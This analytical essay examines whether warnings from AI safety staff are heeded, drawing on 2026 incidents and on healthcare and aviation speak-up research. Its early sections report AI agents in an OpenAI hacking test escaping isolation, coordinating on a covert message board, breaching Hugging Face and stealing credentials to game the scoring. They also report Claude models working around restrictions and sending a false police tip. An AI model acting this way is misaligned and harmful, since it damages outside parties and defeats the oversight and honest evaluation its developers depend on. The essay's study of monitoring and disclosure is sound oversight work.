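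According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same article, employees said they had raised problems with model testing for months, and that OpenAI either ignored them or acted too slowly. They also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged that it needed to move faster.

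Outsiders who reported security flaws had similar trouble. In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats and reported it through OpenAI's official programme. Wardle said the report sat there until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who quickly got it to the right engineers. This is one man's account, and the official programme might have dealt with the report eventually. Still, the same flaw got attention once Wardle reached people inside the company, which makes this the closest of these cases to a test of whether standing affects how a company treats a warning.

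### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They took passwords and private code while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI staff had already seen signs of trouble, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

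| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to contact other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
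| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and fixed some flaws, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the test, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in |

The incident responders who investigated the June alert knew about the message board, but eight days later their own leaders apparently did not.

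One reason may be that staff had grown used to such behaviour. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that the break-in looked to outsiders like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said models had escaped from test environments before, and staff always tried to fix the gaps the models had used. People who have dealt with many harmless escapes may treat the next one as routine, whatever their status in the company.

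The same employee said that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default, although it closely monitored agents on its coding platform. This fits the two employees' complaint, as does OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI built or improved some of this monitoring after it knew what to look for. Also, the two employees may have been asking for something different.

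OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The June test, which continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it, would now be paused unless they could show that it was safe to continue. Like a threshold set before a test, this rule should make a responder's status matter less. But it will sometimes delay important work unnecessarily, and managers who resent the delays may press responders to dismiss alerts sooner.

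### How quickly OpenAI told others

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July.

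OpenAI took about nine days from the first breach on 11 July to recognise its part in it and one more day to disclose it, so almost all of the delay came from failing to detect its involvement. The case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would have disclosed an incident it could have kept secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems and might have traced the attack to the company anyway.

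The earlier signs took much longer to become public. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access around 26 May, but the public did not learn of this until 26 August. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the July activity internally, but it did not mention what staff had seen in May and June. The investigation had only just begun, so the people who wrote the statement may not have known about the earlier signs. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

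No state law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, according to Booth. The laws in California and New York apply to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the New York law, said that an earlier version would have covered this incident, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened the bill. A company that finds a less serious escape can still choose whether to disclose it if there is no outside victim to announce it.

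### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand complete records of what individual agents had done. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

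OpenAI said in July that the models were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators improved on this account, concluding that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system.

But the investigation did not cover how people inside OpenAI had handled the warnings. It focused on 7–13 July and excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation of itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

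Almost everything known about who noticed what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to be careful about what it wrote. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it that same week, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still published the unflattering June decision to let the test continue.

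METR has since said that a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, among other things, the right to interview staff, The Decoder reported. Interviews could show whether the team that saw the agents' messages in May tried to tell anyone.

A court case might also reveal this. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on this. Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend partly on what executives knew, which would make the two employees' e-mails important evidence. The prospect of such lawsuits could make staff at other companies more reluctant to put their worries in writing.

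### More disclosures in September

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September under a new framework for reporting "misalignment", or model behaviour that developers did not intend, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. When staff reviewed older records, they found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

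A rise in disclosures, like a rise in error reports from hospital units, may mean only that people are looking harder. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs using improved methods for finding this kind of behaviour. Employees at other companies probably looked harder too. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar incidents within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

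More searching does not explain everything, however. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the incident, it found that some forms of cheating became more common as training progressed. If reviewers used the same method for early and late records, this increase would reflect a change in the models.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni,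 denied this in an open letter a week later. They had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni, who had been working across the company on its promise to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and had the support of executives and board members.

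Wang said OpenAI told her she had lost her job for opening an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. A just culture is supposed to protect people who promptly report honest mistakes, as Wang did if her account is accurate.

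OpenAI disputes these accounts. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A research leader praised the three researchers' work in an internal memo and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company did not tell reporters which policies the three had broken. No outside review appears to have tested either side's account.

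All three had posted about AI safety in September, in some cases calling for companies to slow down. The timing is consistent with retaliation but isn't strong evidence of it. Many safety researchers spoke publicly that month, so anyone OpenAI fired from its safety staff in October was fairly likely to be among them. Knowing whether OpenAI had punished other employees for handling information the same way would be more informative.

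The researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They may have heard this from people still at the company, but they also had an interest in saying it. There is reason to expect some effect, because employees often judge the danger of speaking up by stories about what happened to others, and OpenAI has not said publicly what was allowed. Someone who does not know which conversation with METR was a mistake may avoid METR altogether. According to the letter, policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make it even harder for employees to know what was allowed.

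The effect could also be small, or limited to contact with outsiders. Colleagues may know more about the three cases than the public does, and some may agree with OpenAI's decision. A company that trusts its safety staff with sensitive information also needs a way to deal with real breaches, or executives may stop sharing that information. Two days after the firings became public, David Robinson published his essay about leaving OpenAI, but departing employees have less to fear from speaking. An anonymous survey of the remaining staff would be better evidence, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

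The three researchers seem to have had status. They said they had worked with executives, board members and outside experts, and the internal memo described them favorably. Such work may have increased their risk, because people with more access to sensitive information have more opportunities to mishandle it or be accused of doing so. But they lacked independence, because the company whose risks they studied could dismiss them.

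### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

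In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

That delay could reflect slow detection, slow reporting, or both. If Anthropic noticed the tip after 55 days and told the police five days later, it would mainly need better monitoring, and giving its safety staff more influence would have done little to shorten the delay. If an evaluator noticed the tip after five days and the company took another 55 to tell the police, the questions would be whom she told and who decided to wait. The total is 60 days in both cases, so a company that discloses an incident should give both the date it happened and the date its staff first noticed it.

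Detection also depended on luck in an earlier case at Anthropic. The company disclosed in April that a model called Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. According to Booth, Anthropic realised this after a researcher having lunch in a park received an e-mail from the model. Without the e-mail, the access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Which losses could low status explain?

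| Case | Where the information stopped | Could low status explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails about monitoring | Executives received the warning but reportedly did not act | Possibly, but so could the deadline |
| Agents' message board | Some staff knew, but leaders of incident response did not | Possibly, but so could habit or unclear rules |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice for about eight days | Only indirectly |
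| False police tip | Anthropic took up to two months to notice it, report it or both | Only if staff noticed it early |

Low status could plausibly explain the message board case. The people who saw the agents' messages may have lacked the confidence to call them dangerous, or may have told someone who did not take the messages seriously. OpenAI's report calls these people only "an internal team", so their rank and role are unknown. But the report also offers a simpler explanation, which is that strange behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Even a respected senior researcher might have been unsure whether two models exchanging notes counted as an incident, or who should report it.

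Status cannot directly explain why nobody noticed the July break-in while it was happening. It may have contributed earlier, though, if executives discounted requests for better monitoring because of who made them. When an organization ignores a warning about its monitoring, its staff will notice fewer problems and so give fewer warnings later. The break-in was a failure of detection, but it may also be connected with the e-mails.

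OpenAI's executives acted on researchers' safety concerns when they cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, months after they had reportedly dismissed the concerns about monitoring. The safety staff's status probably had not risen much over a summer of departures and reorganizations, so the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely reason for the change. The researchers could also point to Astra's poor test results, whereas the two employees were warning that OpenAI might not be able to see what its models were doing.

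## Which training and leadership changes make people speak up more?

Companies that want staff to speak up often start with training or changes in how managers behave, which are easier than changing who reports to whom. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly in small hospital studies. Of the 62 healthcare studies that Grailey and colleagues reviewed, only seven evaluated an intervention.

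Randomized trials give the best evidence because chance decides who gets the training. Studies that follow a trained group and an untrained one over time are weaker because the groups may have differed from the start. Surveys are the weakest because they show only correlation. The choice of outcome also matters, since people who say on a questionnaire that they feel safer may still never challenge a superior, and people who challenge an actor in an exercise may never file a report at work.

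### A trial of one-to-one meetings

The largest of these trials tested whether managers could make their teams feel safer by talking to each member alone. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly divided about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis into three groups, covering more than 7,000 employees in over 65 countries.

For six weeks in autumn 2021, the company asked managers in two of the groups to meet each team member weekly. One group got a page of advice on discussing what mattered to the employee personally, such as career hopes or work-life balance (the "needs" version). The other got a page of advice on removing obstacles to the employee's work (the "tasks" version). Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

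Before and after the trial, employees rated from 0 to 100 how much their team valued different perspectives and how safe they felt sharing feedback with colleagues. The table shows how much more the average of these two ratings rose than it did in the control group. An asterisk marks differences that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.05).

| Team's psychological safety at the start | Needs | Tasks |
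|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +4.4* | +0.4 |
| Middle third | +2.4* | +3.0* |
| Highest third | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| All teams | +1.8* | +0.8 |

The overall gain from the needs version was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This is a small gain, but the intervention was only a few e-mails and a one-page guide that managers could ignore. Calendar data for 138 teams suggest that many did ignore them, since managers in the needs group held only 0.3 to 0.4 more meetings a month with each employee, on a base of about 1.4.

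A separate survey asked employees whether they felt free to speak their mind in the company as a whole without fear of negative consequences. The answers hardly changed, rising by about 0.2 points in the needs group. Castro and colleagues conclude that feeling safer in a team does not automatically carry over to the organization. They may be right, but the margin of error runs from about −1.6 to +2.1, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one on teams.

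The results have other weaknesses. The main analysis covered only 508 teams because the company's survey provider released averages only for teams with at least five responses. If the meetings affected which teams replied, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The final survey came soon after the six weeks ended, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted. In a 2025 revision of their summary, Castro and colleagues add that the meetings worked especially well for junior leaders and mostly male teams, but findings about subgroups are more likely to be due to chance.

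The trial suggests that a safety lead at an AI company could make evaluators somewhat more open with each other at almost no cost. It gives no reason to expect that they would speak up more in a launch meeting run by someone else.

### When the boss is wrong on purpose

Simulations can test behaviour directly by having a senior person make a deliberate mistake. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students each assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. They had learned to seal tissue by burning it before cutting it. The surgeon said things like "Your opinion is important" to a random half of them and things like "Do what I say" to the rest. He later told every student to cut without burning first.

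Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). A few sentences from the person in charge apparently made a large difference. But the trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from encouragement. If 75% of students would have objected to a neutral surgeon, encouragement added only 7 percentage points and discouragement removed 45. If only 35% would have objected, encouragement added 47 points and discouragement removed 5. A company whose managers are indifferent would need to know which case is closer to the truth to predict how much encouragement would help.

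A similar trial with trainee anaesthetists found a weaker effect. In *Power and conflict* (2015), 34 trainees handled an airway emergency with a consultant who was either strict or open. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, giving the trainees four chances to object. The median score for how well trainees challenged the consultant was 3.5 when the consultant was open and 3.0 when the consultant was strict (p = 0.06). With so few trainees, this result is compatible with a useful effect or none. Even trainees with the open consultant often failed to challenge the wrong decisions effectively.

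The anaesthetists had to argue while managing an emergency, and the right treatment may have been less obvious to them than the rule about burning was to the students. An evaluator with an ambiguous test result may also need more than a friendly manager to speak up.

A leader's choice of words may also affect who speaks up. Mona Weiss (2014) ran five simulation studies with a total of 235 healthcare professionals for her doctoral thesis, *Speaking up for patient safety*. When the physician in charge said "we", junior doctors were more inclined to speak up. Nurses were more inclined to do so only if they felt that nurses and physicians were close. People may take "we" to mean the speaker's own profession, so a safety team might not feel included when an engineering manager says it.

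A leader can also include people explicitly, by inviting and appreciating their contributions. In *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior*, Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018) tested this separately from the use of "we". The distinction is useful because a leader can address an explicit invitation to specific people.

### Training the person who should speak

Many hospitals train junior staff to be more assertive because changing a boss's behaviour is awkward. In a careful test of this approach, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2016, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*) gave 35 practising anaesthetists in Boston a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and gave another 36 the workshop afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something the participants should have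 questioned. The group trained beforehand did no better at speaking up in any of the three cases.

Only about a quarter of participants challenged their fellow anaesthetist, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. But the trial was small and would have missed a rise from 25% to 45% more than half the time, so it is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is good evidence against a very large one.

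Raemer and colleagues also asked participants what had kept them from speaking up. The most common answers included expected repercussions, respect for the other person's experience, and uncertainty about whether there was a problem. Having a second opinion helped. Assertiveness training does little for someone who is unsure that anything is wrong, but a colleague who can check an odd result at short notice might help a lot.

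Some longer or more specific courses seem to work better. Hospitals have adapted crew resource management, the communication and teamwork training that airlines give pilots, into programmes such as TeamSTEPPS in the United States. These programmes teach many skills, including how to brief a team and share out tasks, so a team may perform better afterwards even if its junior members don't challenge anyone more often. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor handled a simulated emergency better than those with only general teamwork training.

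A systematic review by O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) found 14 healthcare interventions to improve psychological safety and speaking up, published between 1999 and 2018, with mixed results. A randomized trial of teamwork training for newborn resuscitation had some of the more encouraging results. In a simulation, trained staff asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than untrained staff.

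In another study, anaesthetists learned the "two-challenge rule", which means questioning a doubtful decision a second time if the first answer does not satisfy them. They spoke up more afterwards, but still less than the researchers had expected of people who, unlike those doing real work, knew in advance that they would have chances to practise it.

Two nonrandomized studies in the review compared trained and untrained groups. In one, nurses watched videos of senior staff asking them to speak up, then discussed what stopped them and wrote action plans. Their survey scores for speaking up rose significantly, while a control group's did not. In the other, an emergency department combined role play with staff meetings and individual conversations. Its teamwork scores started out similar to those of the hospital's intensive care unit and ended up higher. Because the study compared only two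 departments, anything else that changed in the emergency department could explain the difference. The researchers also did not separately report the results for the questions about speaking up.

In Weiss's thesis, a training course for mixed teams led nurses to speak up more but had no effect on junior doctors, although both groups had to challenge superiors. A course that works for one profession may therefore not work for another. An AI company might find that training helps its evaluators but not the engineers who work beside them.

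Newer reviews have found few large trials. *Assertiveness in Nursing* (2025) covers 15 studies and notes that an earlier review of assertiveness training found only eight eligible studies. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, which is about reducing unprofessional behaviour among healthcare staff, includes several courses in speaking up. One lasted two hours and involved 20 nurses, another took 45 minutes on a single ward, and a third trained 14 nurses over ten days.

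Even students who have just practised may stay silent. *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* describes a virtual-reality course in which 28 nursing students met at-risk patients. In one scenario 24 students said nothing, while in another only 7 stayed silent. The difference suggests that speaking up depends heavily on how easily people can recognise a problem, and that a single score for willingness to speak up hides most of this variation.

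### Feeling safe, objecting in an exercise and filing a report

Most studies measured only one of these outcomes. The table shows what happened in the studies that are most useful for telling them apart.

| Intervention | Attitudes or feelings | Behaviour in an exercise | Reports at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings about needs | Safer in the team, little change for the company | Not measured | Not measured |
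| Encouraging surgeon | Not measured | 82% objected, against 30% with a discouraging one | Not measured |
| 50-minute workshop | Not measured | No difference found | Not measured |
| Videos for new doctors about speaking up | Some improvement | No significant improvement | Not measured |
| Course on reporting medical events | No significant change | Not measured | No significant change, by staff's own account |
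| Professionalism programme | Staff aware of their role | Not measured | More concerns reported over three years |

The videos for new doctors are the clearest case of a programme that changed only attitudes. In them, experienced physicians described situations from their early careers that had tested their assertiveness. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, new doctors who had seen the videos were more positive about speaking up to seniors than those surveyed before the training, so a company that judged the programme by a questionnaire would have called it a success. But the doctors who had seen the videos did not speak up significantly more in exercises with actors playing patients.

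The few studies that counted events at work are hard to interpret. The professionalism programme taught clinicians to respond when a colleague behaved badly, and reports of such behaviour rose for three years. Near misses and serious events that needed a formal investigation fell markedly after another course, on questioning people in authority. Both results look good, even though one count rose and the other fell. As with the drug errors Edmondson studied, either count could mislead without a separate check on how much went unreported.

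People can also file reports instead of speaking up. Nurses interviewed for *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* relied mainly on the official reporting system and avoided confronting colleagues. A report filed after the event helps future patients, but someone has to object immediately to protect the current one. Similarly, if an AI evaluator files a ticket in the last two days before a launch, the people in the launch meeting may not read it in time.

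### What happens after someone speaks

Encouraging staff to speak up loses its value if the organization doesn't act on what they say. *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a study of staff at seven hospitals, found that organizations urged staff to report unprofessional behaviour but discouraged them by failing to act. Training people to raise concerns in such organizations could even make matters worse, because more of them would learn from experience that it is futile.

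*Speaking Up and Taking Action* (Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2024), the largest study of what happens after someone raises a concern, analysed survey answers from 14,943 clinical staff at a large American health system in 2019 and again in 2021. The survey measured psychological safety and "joint problem-solving", meaning that people treat problems as shared and work out solutions together. One of the statements staff rated was "We view addressing problems as a team effort in this department". The outcome was whether staff thought the organization was making care safer and learning from mistakes.

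Among people who answered alike on joint problem-solving, those who rated psychological safety one point higher on a five-point scale rated improvement 0.57 points higher on average. Each extra point of joint problem-solving was associated with another 0.13 points. Psychological safety was also more strongly linked to perceived improvement where staff solved problems together. This held when the researchers used the 2019 answers to predict the 2021 ones.

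Joint problem-solving mattered more for whether people wanted to stay. Each one-point increase in it was associated with a rise of 0.31 in their intention to stay, close to the 0.39 for psychological safety. That could be important to an AI company that keeps losing experienced evaluators.

Like the survey of intensive care units for newborns, this one cannot establish cause and effect, because the same people rated everything. The sample also includes only staff who answered in both years. It would exclude someone who raised a concern in 2019, got no response and resigned, so the survey may understate the harm of ignoring people.

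None of the 14 interventions in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review tested the simplest response, which is to tell people what happened to their concern. A company could easily test this by randomly choosing half of the concerns its staff raise and guaranteeing the people who raised them a written answer within five days, saying what managers had decided and why. It could then compare how often the two groups raised another concern over the next six months. Managers would sometimes disagree with the concern, but a reply might still help, because it would show the person that someone had considered the problem and let them correct any misunderstanding.

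Training evaluators to speak up may lead them to give more warnings, but their managers may be no more receptive if they still fear missing a launch date. In the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, emergency staff who felt unsafe did not think more highly of a nurse for speaking up.

### Can people feel too safe?

Some researchers doubt that more psychological safety is always better. In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found in five studies that employees did their core duties better at moderate levels of psychological safety than at low ones, but somewhat worse at very high levels. The decline was smaller where staff felt collectively accountable for results.

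Peter Cappelli explained the idea to Knowledge at Wharton with the example of a nurse giving medicine, who should follow the protocol and not try something new. In his view, very high psychological safety may mean that people expect no consequences for poor work, or it may draw their attention from routine tasks to creative ones. He still considers ridicule and threats harmful in any job. But he said "good enough is good enough" and advised managers to stop trying to raise psychological safety further.

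Critics reply that the evidence does not support this advice. Tom Geraghty argues in *Nonlinear PS & Performance* that the paper confuses psychological safety with low standards and conflict avoidance. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* adds that nursing is hardly routine work, and that the declines are very small and based on few data points. Psych Safety has a financial interest in the outcome because it sells training on the subject, but its statistical objection deserves an answer.

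The objection depends on the difference between a curve that flattens and one that falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that performance is 2*s* − 0.15*s*², where *s* is psychological safety on a scale from 1 to 7. The curve peaks where its slope, 2 − 0.3*s*, reaches zero, at about 6.7. Performance is 6.67 there and 6.65 at the top of the scale. A test would correctly detect the bend, but too much safety would lower performance by at most 0.02 points, and only for the few teams above 6.7. To show that very high safety does harm, researchers need enough teams at the top of the scale to measure a fall in performance.

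A study of schools raises a related doubt about relying on psychological safety alone. *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) used three annual surveys, with more than 170,000 teacher responses, to follow 545 public schools in New York City. According to Psych Safety's summary, schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet it. Schools with relatively low safety and high accountability did best. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that without accountability a comfortable workplace can become a place for complaining. But even the "low" safety schools had fairly moderate levels of safety, so the study provides little evidence about workplaces where people are afraid.

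None of this research measured whether people reported problems. A test score or a supervisor's rating could fall slightly while more bad news got through, and a safety team might gladly accept that trade-off. The argument is useful for its point about accountability, since a company can protect evaluators who bring unwelcome results and still expect them to run the tests properly. The Sandoz/Novartis trial also fits the milder claim that raising psychological safety brings little benefit when it is already high, since the meetings had no measurable effect on teams that already felt very safe.

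### A trial an AI company could run

An evaluator who volunteers a doubt before a launch stands out as the person holding everyone up. A company could avoid this by requiring someone on the evaluation team to write a one-page dissent note before each release decision. The note would give the best reasons to think the model is more dangerous than the draft system card suggests and list any tests the team did not finish. The executive who approves the release would have to answer it in writing.

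Nobody would seem disloyal for writing a required note, and requiring an answer would make writing it less futile. But managers might dismiss the note as a formality, and tired evaluators might fill it with harmless objections. It is unclear whether the benefits would outweigh these problems, so the idea needs a trial.

The company could randomly assign half of its evaluation teams to write the notes while the rest continued to raise concerns as usual. The share of important findings that reach the executive in writing before the decision would be a better outcome measure than the number of concerns, which the notes would increase automatically. Independent reviewers who don't know which teams wrote notes would go through the stored records of each team's test runs and list the findings that a reasonable executive would want to know about. Someone else would then check which of those findings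 the executive had received. The company should also record false alarms and days of delay, since it would soon abandon notes that stopped every launch without identifying a real problem.

People behave differently when they know what a study is about. In a trial registered by Gene Chan of the National University Hospital in Singapore and listed by Syfrah, the researchers plan not to tell participants until afterwards that they are measuring willingness to challenge authority. Two raters will score the videos without knowing who had which training. An AI company could likewise describe its trial as a study of release paperwork.

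The main obstacle to the trial is that no company has many evaluation teams. Suppose half of the important findings normally reach the executive and the notes would raise this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the trial would need about 90 findings in each group if the findings were independent. But findings from one team pass through the same manager, so they tend to have similar outcomes. With 10 findings per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The trial would then need about 250 findings, from 25 teams, in each group.

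A company with only five teams in each group could reliably detect a change only if it were about as large as a jump from 50% to 90%. Planting extra problems in the models would not help much. Increasing each team's findings from 10 to 40 would give each group 200 findings instead of 50, but by the same formula these would be worth only about 23 independent findings instead of 18.

A better trial would decide at random, for each launch, whether a team writes dissent notes, so that every team writes them for some releases and not for others. Comparing each team with itself would remove the effect of an unusually good or bad manager. But habits carry over between launches, so an evaluator who has written three dissent notes may start raising the same kind of doubt without one. The trial would then understate the notes' effect.

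Several companies could also run the same trial and pool their results. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an important finding and let the same reviewers read records from every company. Five companies with ten teams each would reach the 50 teams the calculation requires.

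## Do independent channels, auditors and legal protection bring out more?

Even an evaluator whose company trains her to speak up, or makes her write a dissent note, reports bad news to people who control her pay. Other industries have tried to address this with reporting channels outside the hierarchy, outside auditors, and laws against punishing people who speak up. If these measures work, what gets reported should depend less on the status of the person reporting it.

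### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and nearly hit a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the same approach and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA started a reporting programme the following May. It soon recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, in the steps that NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes:

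1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with a name and address on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without revealing who reported it.
3. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
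4. NASA removes all identifying information and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
5. The coded record of a fully analysed report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The strip can protect the reporter's licence. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, as long as the reporter filed within 10 days and the FAA had found no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, so the immunity, like a just culture, does not cover deliberate shortcuts. Crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence don't qualify either.

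The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved. NASA reports that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

### What two million reports can and cannot show

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to make changes, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that warned pilots off a piece of pavement, even though the marking already met the official standard. After another, the FAA promised to correct a discrepancy between two navigation charts.

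These figures show that people use the system and that some reports lead to repairs, but not how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no otherwise similar country without such a system to compare it with.

The number of reports also doesn't reliably show how often things go wrong. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Fewer flights probably explain most of the drop, but we can't tell from the count alone whether safer flying or less willingness to report also contributed. Pilots who fear for their licences also have more reason to report than people with no licence to lose. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not.

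Resources limit the system too. Its director, Linda Connell, once told InvestigateWest that it fully processed only 20% of reports, because funding had stayed flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising. Her figure is old, but it shows that an independent channel can attract more reports than it has the resources to process fully.

### Programmes that include the employer

Many American airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which staff report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The committee tries to agree on what to do about each report. Some repair companies and Boeing in Washington state have similar programmes for mechanics. Air traffic controllers have their own version, according to NASA.

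These committees can fix a problem faster than NASA can, because the employer takes part and knows which aircraft or shift the report concerns. But staff have to trust a process that includes their employer. The union's seat helps, since it gives the reporter an ally whose job doesn't depend on the airline. Most AI evaluators have no union to play this role.

Copying ASRS for AI would run into two other problems. Removing a name usually hides which of an airline's thousands of pilots wrote a report, but if only two people tested a model in a simulated network, a report of three odd runs in forty would identify them however carefully someone edited it. Immunity would also attract fewer reports, because an evaluator has no licence to protect. Governments could instead offer some immunity to companies that promptly report their own near misses, but that would weaken the penalty for causing them.

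### England's speak-up guardians

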